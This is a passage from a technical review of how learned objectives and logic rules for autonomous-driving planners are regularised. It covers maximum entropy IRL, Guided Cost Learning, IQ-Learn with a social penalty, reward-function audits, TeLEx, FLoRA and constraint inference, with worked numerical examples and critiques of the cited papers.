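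Fixing one weight by hand sets the scale of the others only if the right weight is chosen. Fixing the delay weight at 1 still lets the closeness weight grow towards infinity as training maximises the likelihood, but with the closeness weight fixed at 10, training converges to a delay weight of 0.33.

The collision penalty is an obvious weight to fix rather than learn. Good drivers almost never choose plans that end in a crash, so if the candidate set contains such plans, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty grows. If a filter has already removed them, the data provide no information about the penalty. Adding a squared-weight regulariser would make the learned penalty finite in either case, but its value would depend on λ and the generator rather than on the harm that crashes do.

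### Regularising the driver's choices

Instead of limiting the weights, one can change the assumption about how the driver chooses. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises expected reward minus Ω(π), where Ω is a strongly convex function of the policy π. Strong convexity means that Ω curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so that only one policy can be best. Their method finds the reward that maximises

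J(reward, expert's policy) − max J(reward, any policy),

where J is the discounted total of reward minus Ω. A constant reward no longer fits every expert. When Ω is negative entropy, which gives maximum entropy IRL, a constant reward fits only a driver who chooses completely at random. Potential shaping is still possible, so the solution isn't unique.

Other choices of Ω behave differently when the expert avoids some plans altogether. One is based on Tsallis entropy, and in its simplest version Ω is half the sum of the squared probabilities, up to a constant. With weights of (4, 1), this version gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.6, and C and D exactly zero. With (10, 1), A gets a probability of exactly 1, so larger weights can't improve the fit. But every pair of weights that scores A at least one point better than each alternative fits equally well. This is the margin condition again, and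 the designer still has to choose among the weights that satisfy it.

### Smoothness and steady progress

Penalties on the size of weights work less well for neural networks. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), which introduced the method of the same name, points out that different parameters of a network can have drastically different effects on the cost. Its networks have between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. It therefore penalises the costs that the network produces along a motion. If cₜ is the cost at step t, the smoothness penalty is

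Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]².

Costs of 5, 4, 3 and 2 on successive steps incur no penalty because they change at a constant rate. Costs of 5, 2, 4 and 1 incur a penalty of 50. The monotonicity penalty applies to the demonstrations and is meant to make their cost fall steadily as the robot approaches its goal:

Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

As written, it penalises only rises of more than one point per step. A constant cost incurs neither penalty, so only the likelihood makes the cost differ between plans. But *Guided Cost Learning* reports that with small batches the training objective frequently became unbounded unless the demonstrations were included among the sampled alternatives. If A is missing from the sum over plans, training can keep lowering A's cost indefinitely without raising the sum.

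The paper tests each penalty by removing one at a time in two simulated tasks, reaching with an arm and inserting a peg into a hole. The smoothness penalty significantly improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot never inserted the peg. The monotonicity penalty helped in three of the four, so the evidence for it is weaker. Each result is an average over four runs from each of four starting positions.

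Neither penalty made the learned cost reliable in new situations. When a real robot learned to pour almonds into a cup, the policy trained alongside the cost succeeded 84.7% of the time for new cup positions. A new policy trained from the finished cost succeeded only 34% of the time. A planner's scorer is more like the finished cost, because engineers train it once and then use it on new scenes.

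The assumptions also suit robot arms better than cars. A car following another at a steady gap isn't approaching a goal at every moment, and a smoothness penalty would make it harder for the network to represent a sudden change such as a crash.

### What the recordings can still decide

In the motorway example, the recording of A requires only that the ratio of the weights be at least 5. The restrictions gave ratios between 7 and 70, but the driver's behaviour does not favour any of them. The designer chose the ratio indirectly, by choosing λ, the units or the definition of a margin.

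More recordings can reverse some of these decisions. The log-likelihood adds up over scenes while the penalty stays the same size, so the penalty matters less as more scenes are recorded. This applies to trade-offs that good drivers reveal, such as accepting a slightly short gap to avoid a long delay. The penalty keeps its influence over trade-offs they never face, however many scenes are recorded.

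### A penalty that favours considerate driving

Most of these penalties favour objectives that are small or smooth, whatever they mean for other people on the road. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, builds the intended behaviour into the penalty. It starts from IQ-Learn, a method that learns from demonstrations a function Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The reward follows from Q:

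r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. IQ-Learn already includes a term that pulls r towards zero. Koev adds one that pulls it towards a target:

average of [r − λ(cos α × individual reward + sin α × social reward)]².

The individual reward covers progress, speed, arrival and collisions. The social reward is positive when the car slows or stops near a junction to let others go, and negative when it forces them to brake. The designer picks the angle α, which is 0° for a purely selfish target and 90° for a purely social one.

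Koev tested this at a simulated four-way junction, where the car chose among three target speeds and steered automatically. Three artificial experts supplied equal shares of the demonstrations. Each was trained directly on the hand-written rewards at 0°, 45° or 90°.

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn without the social penalty | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Target of 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
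| Target of 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Target of 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| Expert at 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Expert at 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Expert at 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The same mixed recordings produced clearly different driving depending on the target, so the penalty does affect the result. It is less clear that it made the driving safer. Koev highlights that the 45° driver collided less than its expert, but the difference of two percentage points is within the variation between runs. The 45° driver had 0.50 collisions per arrival, close to the selfish driver's 0.53, so it crashed less than the selfish driver mainly because it crossed less often. The experts at 0° and 45° had 0.41 and 0.46 collisions per arrival, so a designer who already had these hand-written rewards would have done better to train on them directly.

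A test in a simpler grid world isolates the effect of λ. With the target at 0°, the car still yielded when λ was 0.5 or lower and drove straight across when λ was 1.0 or higher, and its success rate rose from below 40% to nearly 100%. Koev interprets the penalty as setting the social character of the driving and the demonstrations as supplying the skill. But at 0° the target is just the hand-written individual reward, which rewards the car for arriving, so some of the skill probably came from the designer too. Koev also describes λ = 0 as ordinary IQ-Learn, but the formula still has an extra penalty on r² at that setting, because λ changes the size of the target and not the weight of the penalty.

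The recordings contained no human driving, and the social reward does not account for pedestrians and cyclists. Koev had also planned to test whether the penalty could counteract malicious demonstrations but ran out of time. The method's main advantage is that anyone can compare the angle the designer chose with the angle measured from the car's behaviour. For targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, the measured angles at the junction were 0°, 30° and 131°.

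### Auditing the trade-offs

An engineer can check a set of weights, whatever restriction produced it, by working out the trades it implies. With weights of (4, 1), the car would give up 4 m/s of speed to avoid losing one second of time gap. On a road with a limit of 15 m/s, it would slow to 11 m/s rather than drive at the limit one second too close. A person can judge whether that is too cautious. The weights (3.8, 0.24) look similar, but with them the car would give up 16 m/s, so it would stop completely to avoid losing that second. These figures depend on the ratio of the weights, not their scale. A neural network has no single ratio, but an engineer can worsen one feature of a plan and measure how much another must improve to restore the score.

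Knox and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the objective, while failing any of the others is a warning:

- it rewards ways of driving, such as staying in lane, instead of outcomes;
- it ranks two trips in an order that people would agree is wrong;
- it accepts more risk than people do;
- it contains a loophole, such as reward for progress that a car can collect by driving in circles;
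- it leaves out an outcome that matters;
- it counts the same outcome twice;
- its designers tuned it by trial and error;
- its published description is incomplete.

In a review of 19 publications, 13 clearly failed to separate outcomes from ways of driving. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Learned objectives can have the same fault, because engineers usually choose their features. A short time gap, for example, is a sign of danger but not itself a harm.

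The second check showed that seven of nine reward functions ranked crashing halfway above staying parked. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for a completely destructive collision. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway collects about 501 points, while a parked car collects none.

The third check applies to rewards that pass the second. It finds the probability of success, p, at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying put:

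G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. For a reward designed for crossing junctions, Knox and colleagues estimated −1 for staying put, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash, so p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving even if one attempt in seven ends in a crash. Over a 20 m crossing, the break-even rate is one collision every 110 m. The strictest of the nine tolerates one about every kilometre.

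Koev's individual reward also fails the second check. It subtracts 0.15 points for each one-second decision and 0.5 for running out of time, so a car that stands still for the full 20 seconds scores −3.5. A collision subtracts 2 points and ends the episode, so a car that crashes immediately scores higher than one that stands still. This may help explain why the driver trained with that reward collided in 29% of its trips.

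*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that problems like these also affect the objectives of planners built from separate modules. Knox and colleagues suggest using their checks on learned rewards, since there is usually no true reward to compare a learned one with. The checks need a human standard of acceptable risk. They raise the possibility of expressing every outcome in money, using figures such as the 11.6 million dollars at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

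Maximum entropy IRL leaves an unknown constant in the scores of each scene, so the total scores for crashing and parking may not be comparable if the trips go through different scenes or differ in length. A fair test compares two plans from the same scene over the same few seconds, such as one that hits the car ahead and one that brakes in time.

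## Constraining the form and thresholds of learned driving rules

A weighted objective lets a planner trade any feature for any other, and its scores don't show where driving stops being acceptable. A rule such as "always keep a safe gap" includes a limit. But learning rules from good driving has the same problem as learning weights, because a rule that every plan satisfies fits the recordings perfectly. FLoRA, a framework by Xiong and colleagues, learns both the limits and how they combine, and uses two kinds of regularisation to avoid such rules.

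### How a logical rule scores a plan

The basic unit is a predicate, a yes-or-no driving condition with an adjustable threshold, such as "the time gap is safe". In FLoRA a predicate returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means true, a negative one means false, and the distance from zero expresses confidence. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, combines predicates with a few operations:

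- "always" takes the lowest value over the time steps of the plan;
- "eventually" takes the highest value over the time steps;
- "and" takes the lower of two values;
- "or" takes the higher of two values;
- "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign, and the predicate "the car is stopped" has the values −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 at five successive moments. "Always stopped" scores −0.9 and is false, while "eventually stopped" scores 0.4 and is true. A rule of the form "if X, then Y" means the same as "not X, or Y", so its value is the higher of −X and Y.

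The four motorway plans need only two predicates. Let "the gap is safe" be tanh(0.5 − closeness) and "the pace is reasonable" be tanh(5 − delay), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Plan | Gap is safe | Pace is reasonable | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the driver's plan | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| B, slightly closer and faster | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
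| C, tailgating | −0.76 | 1.00 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| D, stopping in a live lane | 0.46 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.46 |

If the rule joins its predicates with "and", plans A and B pass, while C and D fail. A plan's score is then the score of its worst predicate, so good progress can't compensate for a dangerous gap. Zero serves as the cut-off, which the learned weights could not provide. If the rule joins its predicates with "or", all four plans pass, and the tailgating plan has the highest score before rounding.

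The thresholds in this example are invented. The recording of plan A fits any closeness limit of zero or more and any delay limit of 2 m/s or more, so a learning method needs some other basis for choosing 0.5 and 5.

### Fitting limits as tightly as possible

One possible criterion for choosing a rule is tightness, which favors the strictest limits that the recordings still satisfy. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *TeLEx* for systems where there are no bad examples and experiments would be unsafe. Their method learns the numbers in a rule whose form the user supplies.

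They illustrate the difficulty with a car that starts to turn. The rule requires its speed to fall to some limit or below within six seconds, and in the recording it falls to 8. The ordinary score for such a rule is the margin by which the recording satisfies it, so a limit of 8 scores 0, a limit of 10 scores 2 and a limit of 1,000 scores 992. A learner that maximises this score will choose the largest limit available, regardless of how the car was driven.

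Minimising the distance from zero would favour a limit of 8, but it has a practical flaw. A limit of 7.99, which the recording breaks, would look almost as good. Jha and colleagues instead replace the amount to spare, r, with

1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

where β is at least 1 and controls the sharpness. This function is negative when the recording breaks the limit, zero when it exactly meets it, and highest just inside. With β = 10, the peak is at r = 0.24, so the learner would choose a speed limit of about 8.24. A limit of 10 scores 0.36 and a limit of 1,000 about 0.001. Raising β to 20 moves the peak to 0.15. The function is also smooth, which let Jha and colleagues use gradients and find limits 30 to 100 times faster than with a gradient-free search.

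They tried the method on 221 seconds of driving on a main road in the San Francisco Bay Area. It learned a speed limit of 22.01, in the recording's units, for moments when the steering angle exceeded 0.2 in either direction. The allowed range for the limit was 15 to 25, and the recording satisfied the learned rule with 0.004 to spare. They also learned steering torque limits of 1.06 in one direction and 1.25 in the other. That difference probably reflects the particular turns in such a short drive rather than a requirement of safe driving.

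The most extreme demonstration sets a tight limit, so one careless moment can make the limit too loose. If every demonstration is careful, the limit may be too strict. If the motorway rules were fitted tightly to plan A alone, they would allow no closeness and no delay above 2 m/s. They would reject tailgating and stopping, but they would also reject plan B.

The form of a rule matters as much as its thresholds. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applied TeLEx to 20 paths around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side, and notes that the user had to provide the templates. One template bounded the position with a single box. Any box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains at least part of the obstacle, so even the tightest such rule would permit a collision. A later version of *TeLEx* (2019) adds a way to build the form of a rule from simpler pieces.

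*Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a technique for setting limits with a known error rate, to learn predicates that correctly describe future motions from the same source. This helps ensure that a planner's rule won't reject too much good driving, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the rule rejects bad driving, since a rule that is always true correctly describes every motion.

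### How FLoRA learns the form of a rule

FLoRA learns the form and thresholds of its rules together. Xiong and colleagues supply condition predicates, which describe the situation, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and action predicates, which describe the planned behavior, such as whether the car stops. The goal is to learn rules that each require an action when certain conditions hold.

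Three kinds of layer turn the predicates into a rule. A temporal layer applies "always", "eventually" or no operation to each predicate. Stacking two of these layers allows combinations such as "eventually always". A propositional layer then forms every pair of the results, can negate either member, and joins the two with "and" or "or". With 83 predicates, there are 3,403 pairs. Finally, an aggregation layer joins neighbouring pairs with "and" or "or" until a single formula remains.

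Gradient-based training can't make an abrupt choice between "and" and "or", so each choice begins as a blend. A selection gate averages the results of all available operators, using learned weights. A negation gate multiplies its input by tanh(w), where w is learned, so it can move gradually between keeping the input's sign and reversing it. The minima and maxima are also smoothed.

After training, Xiong and colleagues extract a readable formula by keeping the operator with the largest weight in each selection gate and the sign of each negation gate. They then remove redundant parts with a standard algorithm and rewrite the rest as conditions and actions. In their example, three pairs reduce to "if P₂ holds, then P₁ must always hold or P₃ must eventually hold".

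The readable rule extracted from the trained network matches it only if each gate puts nearly all its weight on one operator. Suppose a gate gives 60% of its weight to "and" and 40% to "or", and its inputs are 0.5 and −0.3. The blend is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the network accepts the plan. The extracted rule uses only "and", so it scores the plan −0.3 and rejects it.

### Why good driving alone produces empty rules

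FLoRA's basic training maximises the average score of the demonstrations. Unlike maximum entropy IRL, it doesn't compare each demonstration with other plans, so nothing pushes any score down.

When a rule is trained only on good driving, training can raise its score in two ways without capturing what makes the driving good. It can loosen the thresholds, because raising an acceleration limit can only raise the score of "acceleration is below the limit". It can also join a predicate to its negation with "or". If the predicate has the value x, the result is the higher of x and −x, which is never negative whatever the threshold. Testing on held-out recordings of good driving wouldn't reveal either fault, because a rule that permits all driving would pass too.

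The regularisers work against these two faults separately. After each batch of demonstrations, FLoRA moves every threshold θ a small step in the direction that lowers the score:

θ ← θ − α × sign(∂score/∂θ).

The step size is always α, regardless of how strongly the score depends on the threshold. The step raises the threshold for a minimum distance and lowers the threshold for a maximum acceleration. FLoRA also adds a fixed amount, β (unrelated to the β in TeLEx), to the weight on "and" in each gate of the aggregation layer, up to a maximum. Both adjustments restrict the objective, much as penalties on numerical weights do, but they favour strict rules instead of small numbers.

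Xiong and colleagues illustrate the preference for "and" with a lane-changing rule. "The car is in a lane or keeps a safe distance" is too permissive, and replacing "or" with "and" corrects it. However, the training algorithm as printed adds weight to "and" only in the aggregation layer, while the operator within a pair like this one is set in the propositional layer. The algorithm does act directly when a predicate and its opposite are in different pairs that the aggregation layer joins.

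### Where a threshold settles

A simplified calculation shows how much the regulariser itself can decide. Take one predicate, tanh(θ − a), where a is the acceleration in a demonstration and θ is the limit. Call θ − a the slack. The slope of tanh is sech², so plain gradient ascent with learning rate η raises the limit by η × sech²(slack) at each step, and the regulariser lowers it by α. The limit stops moving when

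η × sech²(slack) = α.

With the paper's settings, η = 10⁻⁴ and α = 10⁻⁵, sech² must equal 0.1, which gives a slack of about 1.8 units. If α were ten times smaller, the slack would be about 3.0. With α = 0, the limit would keep rising, but more and more slowly. The designer's settings determine the size of the slack, which starts from a point determined by the demonstrations.

What the rule permits then depends on the units. If this calculation used plan A to set each motorway limit separately, the rule would allow the car to be up to 1.8 s too close and up to 3.8 m/s below the speed limit. It would therefore permit tailgating, which is 1.5 s too close. If the designer measured closeness in tenths of a second, the 1.8 s allowance would shrink to 0.18 s, and the rule would reject tailgating but also plan B.

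Unusual demonstrations affect the limit less here than with a tight fit. Suppose 99 demonstrations have a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and one has 3.0 m/s². A tight fit would put the limit at about 3.0. In the simplified version of FLoRA, the unusual demonstration moves the limit only from 2.32 to 2.35, so that demonstration still violates the finished rule. This is an advantage if the driver was careless, but a drawback if the driver braked hard to avoid a child.

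In this calculation, a rule that starts much too strict can become stricter, even though good driving breaks it. If the limit starts more than 1.8 units below the accelerations in the demonstrations, the slope of tanh is too small to counter the regulariser, and the limit keeps falling.

FLoRA's actual training differs from this in two ways. It uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, so a small but steady gradient can still produce a nearly full-sized step. Each predicate also belongs to a larger formula, which changes how strongly the score depends on it. FLoRA's limits may therefore differ from 1.8, but the method still balances a learning rate against a fixed step.

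### Testing the regularisers

Xiong and colleagues tested the regularisers by changing one setting while keeping the other at its chosen value. They trained ten times at each setting, on scenes in which the car follows another vehicle, and measured the share of learned rules that were trivial. They also counted the epochs (passes through the data) before the score on held-out demonstrations stopped improving.

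| Threshold step α | Trivial share | Epochs | Weight added to "and", β | Trivial share | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 99 | 10⁻² | 0 | 131 |
| 10⁻⁵ (chosen) | 0 | 37 | 10⁻³ (chosen) | 0 | 37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | 24 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 27 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 13 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Every rule was trivial when either regulariser was off, and no rule was trivial at the chosen settings. Both regularisers are necessary, probably because each alone still allows one kind of trivial rule. A rule that joins predicates with "and" is still trivial if their limits are so loose that they always hold, and a rule that joins a predicate to its opposite with "or" is always true, however tight the limit.

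This is strong evidence that the regularisers prevent trivial rules in car-following scenes. It is less certain whether the same settings work in other scenes, because the test covered only one of the nine scenario types. The table also does not show how the learned limits changed with α. Two settings could both avoid trivial rules while one produced a lenient comfort limit and the other a strict one, and counting trivial rules would not reveal the difference.

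### The limits and rules that FLoRA learned

For the main experiments, Xiong and colleagues used 63 condition predicates and 20 action predicates covering safety, comfort, efficiency and the surroundings. They wrote the predicates with help from a language model and checked them by hand. They then trained ten logic structures on nuPlan recordings from all four cities and combined them into one scorer.

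The comfort predicate compares a plan's highest acceleration in each of four directions with a separate limit and takes the tanh of the smallest margin, so a plan is comfortable only if it stays within all four limits. The learned limits below, in m/s², are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Direction | Limit from the user study | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.23 | 1.10 ± 0.21 |
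| Backward | 1.13 | 1.045 ± 0.12 |
| Left | 0.98 | 0.90 ± 0.11 |
| Right | 0.98 | 0.95 ± 0.51 |

The reference limits come from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, who measured the discomfort of 23 people in a moving driving simulator at peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s². All four learned averages are within 11% of these limits, even though the training data contained no passenger ratings. This is encouraging, but the paper reporting the learned averages doesn't give the thresholds' starting values. They might have started near the limits and stayed there because the optimiser took small steps.

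The limit for acceleration to the right varied by more than half its value. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to differences between driving environments, such as Boston's narrow streets and Las Vegas's wide roads. But the standard deviations measure variation between training runs. Unless the runs used different recordings, the variation suggests that the data and the regularisers did not fully determine the limit, and that it depended partly on chance in the training.

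The learned logic included three rules that appeared in almost every experiment:

- the car must always stay in the drivable area;
- if the time to collision is always safe, the plan must always be comfortable;
- if the car exceeds the speed limit, it must eventually overtake.

The comfort rule allows hard braking in an emergency, which a fixed penalty on discomfort would discourage. But on its own, it can favour dangerous plans. A plan that scores −0.9 for a safe time to collision and −0.5 for comfort gets 0.9 under the rule, because the rule's condition, a safe time to collision, is clearly false. A plan that scores 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for comfort gets only 0.2. The scorer therefore needs another rule that requires a safe time to collision, joined to this one by "and".

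### Driving with the learned rules

Xiong and colleagues used the learned rules to choose among 15 plans from the PDM-Closed planner's generator in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. They compared the learned rules with PDM-Closed's hand-written scoring rules and with a neural critic, a network that scores plans, from earlier work that Xiong co-wrote. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned rules scored 0.92 across all scenarios when other traffic replayed its recorded motion, compared with 0.90 for the hand-written rules and 0.79 for the critic. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, the scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81, respectively.

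The learned rules beat the neural critic in all nine scenario types and in both settings. The comparison with the expert rules is closer:

| Scenario type | Expert rules, replayed traffic | Learned rules, replayed traffic | Expert rules, reactive traffic | Learned rules, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Following | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
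| Near static objects | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Near vulnerable road users | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Turning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Stopping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Starting | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stationary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Traversing | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With replayed traffic, the learned rules did better in five types, tied in two and did worse in two. With reactive traffic, they did better in six, tied in two and did worse in one. The paper's text assigns these counts to the opposite settings, apparently by mistake.

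An overall lead of 0.02 is small, and the paper reports no variation between repeated tests, but the lead is still notable because Dauner and colleagues designed the expert scoring function to closely resemble nuPlan's own evaluation. On the test scenes they designed, the learned rules scored 0.94 with replayed traffic, the same as a replay of the human drivers, so there was little room for improvement. With reactive traffic, the learned rules scored 0.93 and the human replay only 0.80. This doesn't mean that the learned rules drive better than people, because a replayed driver can't respond when the surrounding cars depart from the recording.

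Results with other generators are more persuasive. When the plans came from a sampler that varies acceleration and timing, the learned rules scored 0.89 with replayed traffic and the expert rules 0.83. When Xiong and colleagues made plans by shifting a learned planner's output sideways, the scores were 0.86 and 0.81. The expert rules were written for PDM-Closed's generator, and the learned rules seem to depend less on where the plans come from. A test with PDM-Hybrid adds little, because that planner changes PDM-Closed's plans only after the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller uses only those two seconds to drive the car.

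The learned and expert rules may have used different forecasts of other vehicles' motion, which complicates the comparison. Xiong and colleagues say they follow PDM-Closed in treating that motion as known in both training and testing, but PDM-Closed assumes constant speed and direction. If the expert rules kept that assumption in the tests, the learned rules had better information. The expert rules scored 0.93 and 0.92 on Dauner and colleagues' test scenes, matching the scores Dauner and colleagues published. The match is consistent with the expert rules having kept the assumption, but doesn't prove it.

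Removing forecasts from PDM-Closed lowered its score in this simulator from 92 to 86 out of 100 with reactive traffic. The learned rules kept their lead in reactive traffic, where vehicles can depart from their recordings, so perfect foresight is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Still, a limit learned from known futures might leave too little margin for a real car, whose forecasts are uncertain.

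The simulations also test only how well the rules rank 15 plans. FLoRA treats a score above zero as acceptable. This cut-off would be FLoRA's main advantage over a weighted objective, but no experiment measures how often it accepts a bad plan or rejects a good one.

### Rules with several conditions

Many driving rules apply only when several conditions hold at the same time. For example, a car might have to slow down if it is near a crossing and a pedestrian is waiting. Xiong and colleagues present a theorem that their layers can express any rule of this kind, but the printed proof contains an error.

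For conditions c₁ and c₂ and an action a, the proof forms the pairs "not c₁, or a" and "not c₂, or a" and joins them with "and". The result requires the action if either condition holds. The car would have to slow down at every empty crossing, and for every waiting pedestrian even if there was no crossing nearby. Joining the pairs with "or" gives the intended rule. If the car slows down, all three versions are satisfied, so only the cases in which it doesn't can tell them apart:

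| Near a crossing | Pedestrian waiting | Intended rule | Pairs joined by "and" | Pairs joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Yes | No | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| No | No | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The repair is simple for one action. To require several actions, the aggregation layer must join pairs with "or" within each group, then join the groups with "and". The proof doesn't show that a chain of neighbouring pairs can always be grouped that way.

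The error doesn't invalidate the driving results, but correcting it conflicts with the regulariser. Rules with several conditions need "or" in the aggregation layer, where the regulariser favours "and". The three rules that Xiong and colleagues highlight have at most one condition each, so they don't show whether FLoRA can learn a more complicated rule despite the regulariser.

### When regularisation removes a real rule

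Xiong and colleagues write that their constraints remove only spurious shortcuts, because the demonstrations will keep reinforcing any rule that captures something important. They don't prove this, and their results include an exception. In scenes where overtaking is rare, the rule that allows speeding while overtaking sometimes turned into a plain speed limit. Allowing speeding while overtaking may be just as valid in those scenes, but few demonstrations supported it.

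The training settings make such losses plausible. Each batch adds 0.001 to the weight on "and", while the learning rate is 0.0001 and Adam's steps are usually about that size or smaller. At first, the demonstrations therefore can't reverse the increase in the weight on "and", even if they all favour "or". Training can select "or" only after the weight on "and" reaches its maximum, which the paper doesn't specify. These design choices largely determine how much evidence is enough for an exception.

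A rule can also fit the training data, exclude many plans and still be wrong. Speeds in nuPlan reach about 15 m/s, so "never exceed 15 m/s" would fit the recordings and pass a test that rejects trivial rules, but it would be dangerous on a motorway. Inferring limits from what good drivers avoid has the same problem, since drivers may avoid something because it is unacceptable or because they never had a reason to do it.

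FLoRA's predicates supply much of the knowledge about bad driving that the recordings lack. An engineer had already provided a predicate for leaving the drivable area, so FLoRA didn't have to learn from the recordings that this matters. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that FLoRA can only find relationships between predicates that people give it. For example, it can't learn a rule against blocking an ambulance unless someone writes a predicate for that, however the regularisers are set.

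A journal version of FLoRA came out in April 2025. FLoRA proposes using language models to suggest new predicates and adding accident data as it becomes available. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites FLoRA, but some newer scorers get their rules from other sources. *SparseDriveV2*, for example, trains its scorer partly on the scores that a rule-based teacher gives every candidate plan for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

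## Inferring limits from what good drivers avoid

FLoRA needs regularisers because its training leaves out the plans a good driver turned down. Constraint inference uses those plans to infer limits. If the driver's aim is already known, and the driver passed up a plan that would have served it better, some limit may have ruled that plan out. Because this method produces a limit instead of a weight, it could supply the cut-off that maximum entropy IRL lacks.

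### What a declined gap reveals

Suppose a driver waiting to join a main road lets a 4-second gap in the traffic pass and joins in a 7-second gap ten seconds later. If drivers care only about waiting time, the driver would have taken the first gap unless doing so broke some rule. If that rule is a minimum gap, the minimum is above 4 s and no more than 7 s. If the same driver joins in a 5-second gap the next day, the upper limit falls to 5 s. Recordings of good driving alone can therefore give both a lower and an upper bound on the minimum gap.

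The upper bound requires only that the driver obeys the rule, but the lower bound depends on the assumed objective. Suppose joining in the first gap would have required hard acceleration, which the driver dislikes as much as 12 seconds of waiting. The driver would then prefer to wait ten seconds even without a minimum gap, so the recording is no evidence of one. Overestimating how much drivers dislike hard acceleration is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the learner will then attribute the wait to comfort and miss a real limit.

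The driver may also not have seen the gap. If a lorry hid a 6-second gap, the learner would set the minimum above 6 seconds, and a planner with that limit would wait unnecessarily at junctions. The recording of the driver accepting a 5-second gap would then contradict the inferred limit, showing that one of the assumptions is wrong but not which one.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest of the behavior. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found remains, and these methods settle part of it by assumption.

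### Generating the plans a driver could have taken

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this inference into an algorithm. It requires the demonstrations, their cost function, a model of how the vehicle moves, and the start and goal of each trip. For each demonstration, it samples other physically possible motions that reach the same goal at lower cost. Hit-and-run sampling starts from one such motion, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps the cost low enough, and repeats. Over many repetitions, the samples cover the set of lower-cost motions evenly.

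The algorithm then divides the possible conditions into cells and looks for a way of marking each cell 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe) such that

- the marks along every demonstration add up to 0;
- the marks along every cheaper motion add up to at least 1.

A long motion is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore change only short stretches of a demonstration. If only one point has moved, that point must be the violation. The algorithm marks each cell safe in turn, and if no solution remains, that cell is certainly unsafe.

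One test used a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. About 33.5 million forbidden regions were possible at the start. Four demonstrations alone reduced these to 256, and adding the paths that scored better than the demonstrated ones left three. No further demonstration could have distinguished between those three, because no task had a better-scoring path through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

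Chou and colleagues also prove that if the vehicle moves at most Δx per time step, the only points this approach can show to be unsafe lie within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. Points deeper inside matter less, since a car has to cross the edge to reach them. The cost function is a more serious restriction. When the cost is path length, a straight demonstration provides no information, because no shorter path exists. Similarly, a driver already travelling at their preferred speed reveals nothing about the speed limit.

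Some lower-cost motions are safe, but the driver missed them. Chou and colleagues tested this with people steering round a box and between trees in a driving simulator. If a person's drive had cost c, they treated motions with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe, and the probability of being unsafe fell steadily from there to zero at c. The error was the highest in any of their experiments, which they had expected because some motions would get the wrong label.

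The tolerance can determine which plans the learner forbids. In the motorway example, if delay is the only cost, A costs 2, B costs 1 and C costs 0. A learner that assumes the driver of A was optimal will forbid both B and C. Suppose it instead allows for drivers whose cost is up to 2.5 times the best possible, a factor that the recording of A does not determine. It will then forbid only plans that cost less than 0.8, which rules out C but not B.

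### Choosing the most likely limit

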